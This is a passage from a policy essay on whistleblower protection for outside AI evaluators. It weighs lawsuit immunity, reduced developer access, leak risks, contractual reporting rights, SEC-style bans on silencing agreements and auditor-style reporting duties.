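Protection against lawsuits may be the most useful remedy for a nonprofit with a few dozen staff. The law could bar claims for breach of contract and trade-secret theft over a protected report, let a judge dismiss them early, and make the developer pay the evaluator's legal costs. Barring contract claims would fill a gap in the federal trade-secret immunity, which does not clearly cover them. This protection also would not force the evaluator and developer to keep working together.

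### The case against covering evaluators

The most serious objection is that developers might give fewer outside evaluators access. A company needs employees to build its models, but under current American law it can usually choose not to have evaluators. If evaluators gained new rights to report a company to the government, its lawyers might advise giving them less information or shorter contracts, and the public could then learn less than it does now.

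Whether this cost would outweigh the benefit depends on how developers react. As an illustration, suppose evaluators would find a serious danger in each of ten assessments, and would report five of the dangers to the authorities without legal protection and eight with it. The law would then produce more reports unless it prevented at least four of the ten assessments. Lawmakers should accept fewer lost assessments than that, because developers often correct problems that evaluators find but nobody reports to a government, and because the companies that shut evaluators out might be the ones with the most to hide.

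Nobody has good evidence of how strong this effect would be. Anthropic and OpenAI have both expanded evaluators' access since August, when the EU's broader whistleblower rules began to apply to AI. This is mildly reassuring, but the companies may not expect those rules to cover their work in California. The risk would be smaller if a law also required outside assessment, because developers could not then avoid evaluators altogether.

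Developers also worry that reports will leak their secrets. The bill partly addresses this concern, because it protects reports to authorities and does not mention publication. Congress could go further by requiring evaluators to use secure channels and submit only the information needed to explain the danger. For example, an evaluator could report that a company left out three of ten test results without disclosing the model's full architecture. But government agencies can leak too, and the bill protects reports to any member of Congress, even though sharing details of a biological test that way would be risky.

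Gitau and colleagues would also protect some public disclosures, which strengthens this objection. An employee could go public if earlier reports had failed, official channels were futile, or there was an imminent and serious danger. They would exclude classified information. The Whistleblower Protection Act already protects many federal employees who speak to the press, so they go too far in describing direct disclosure to the public as unprecedented for employees in the United States. Congress could still cover evaluators by protecting their confidential reports, without giving them a new right to publish secrets.

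Another argument against a new law is that evaluators can negotiate their own publication rights, as METR did with Anthropic, and that negotiation is faster than legislation. But SecureBio and Transluce accepted tighter limits on publication, and an evaluator with less bargaining power may have to choose between worse terms and no access.

A right to publish also belongs mainly to the organisation, whose interests can differ from those of its staff. If an organisation left out a finding to protect its relationship with a developer, that right would not help a researcher who disagreed. A whistleblower law could protect her against both her employer and the developer.

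Evaluators may also misjudge what they see. In the invented case, the developer might have sent the other three results to the regulator in a confidential appendix that the researcher didn't know about. Such mistakes are more likely when evaluators have narrow access, and when they rely on AI models to summarise records that are too long to read, as the Hugging Face investigators did.

The bill's "reasonable belief" standard is meant for this situation, since it protects someone who makes an honest mistake but not someone who invents an accusation. A mistake in a confidential report also does fairly little harm, because the regulator can discover it by asking the developer for the missing results before anyone publishes anything. But an agency without technical staff could overreact to a false alarm or ignore a real problem, so whistleblower protection is of limited use unless somebody in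 government can understand the report.

### Could something else do the job?

Contractual reporting rights would be the quickest improvement. A developer could agree that its NDA does not prevent an evaluator or its staff from reporting a serious danger to a named authority. It could also agree to let the evaluator keep its access while the authority investigates. Unlike a law that applies only in one country, the same clause could cover an American nonprofit, a British company and reports to both governments.

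Protecting evaluators by contract would not require Congress to act, but the developer would have to agree, and the developers most likely to retaliate would have the least reason to agree. A researcher might also be unable to enforce an agreement that only her employer signed, so a good clause would give individual staff the right to enforce it.

The AIWI–CARMA amendments cover only people given access under a written agreement, so an academic who tests a public chatbot without the company's permission would need a separate **safe harbour for uninvited researchers**. The US Justice Department took a step in this direction in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges for good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind private companies.

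**A ban on silencing agreements** would come closer to what evaluators need. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to enforce one, breaks the rule. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' approval. The SEC did not need to show that the promise had silenced anyone.

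This approach addresses the fear of breaking a contract, which can stop people from reporting at all. Gitau and colleagues argue that many people stay silent because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that an NDA forbids them to speak. Even a clause that a court would refuse to enforce can deter a researcher who cannot afford a lawsuit.

The rule is also useful because it applies outside employment. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that discouraged its clients from going to the SEC. But the AIWI–CARMA draft begins with "No employer" and protects only a "covered individual", so it would depend on the same definitions that leave evaluators out of the bill. If Congress followed the SEC's broader wording, it could stop developers from silencing evaluators without having to decide whether a developer is their employer. Such a rule would still not protect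 an evaluator that lost its access after speaking.

**A duty to report** would take some of the decision out of evaluators' hands. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act sets out what a company's financial auditor must do after finding signs of an illegal act:

1. The auditor investigates whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred, and tells management and the audit committee unless it is clearly trivial.
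2. If the act has a material effect on the company's accounts, management does not fix the problem, and this is serious enough to affect the auditor's report or make the auditor resign, the auditor reports to the full board.
3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of its notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns.

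The law also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in that report. A similar procedure for evaluators would give the developer a chance to correct mistakes before the government became involved. Developers would also find it harder to shop around for a discreet evaluator, because every evaluator would have the same duty to report. A report required by law might do less damage to the evaluator's relationship with the developer than a voluntary one.

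But financial auditors have accounting standards and decades of case law to guide what they report. Evaluators do not yet agree on how to measure many dangerous capabilities, let alone on when a result should trigger a legal duty to report. If the penalty for staying silent were severe, evaluators might report every ambiguous result or avoid tests that could oblige them to report. Section 10A was already in force when Arthur Andersen audited Enron, and the firm still did not raise the alarm.

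A reporting duty would therefore fit best within a system of licensed evaluators, where a regulator could define what they must report and check whether they do. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting an imminent catastrophic risk is a narrow version of this idea. The deadline would apply only to licensed verifiers, so a nonprofit working under a private agreement would still depend on its contract and on whistleblower law.
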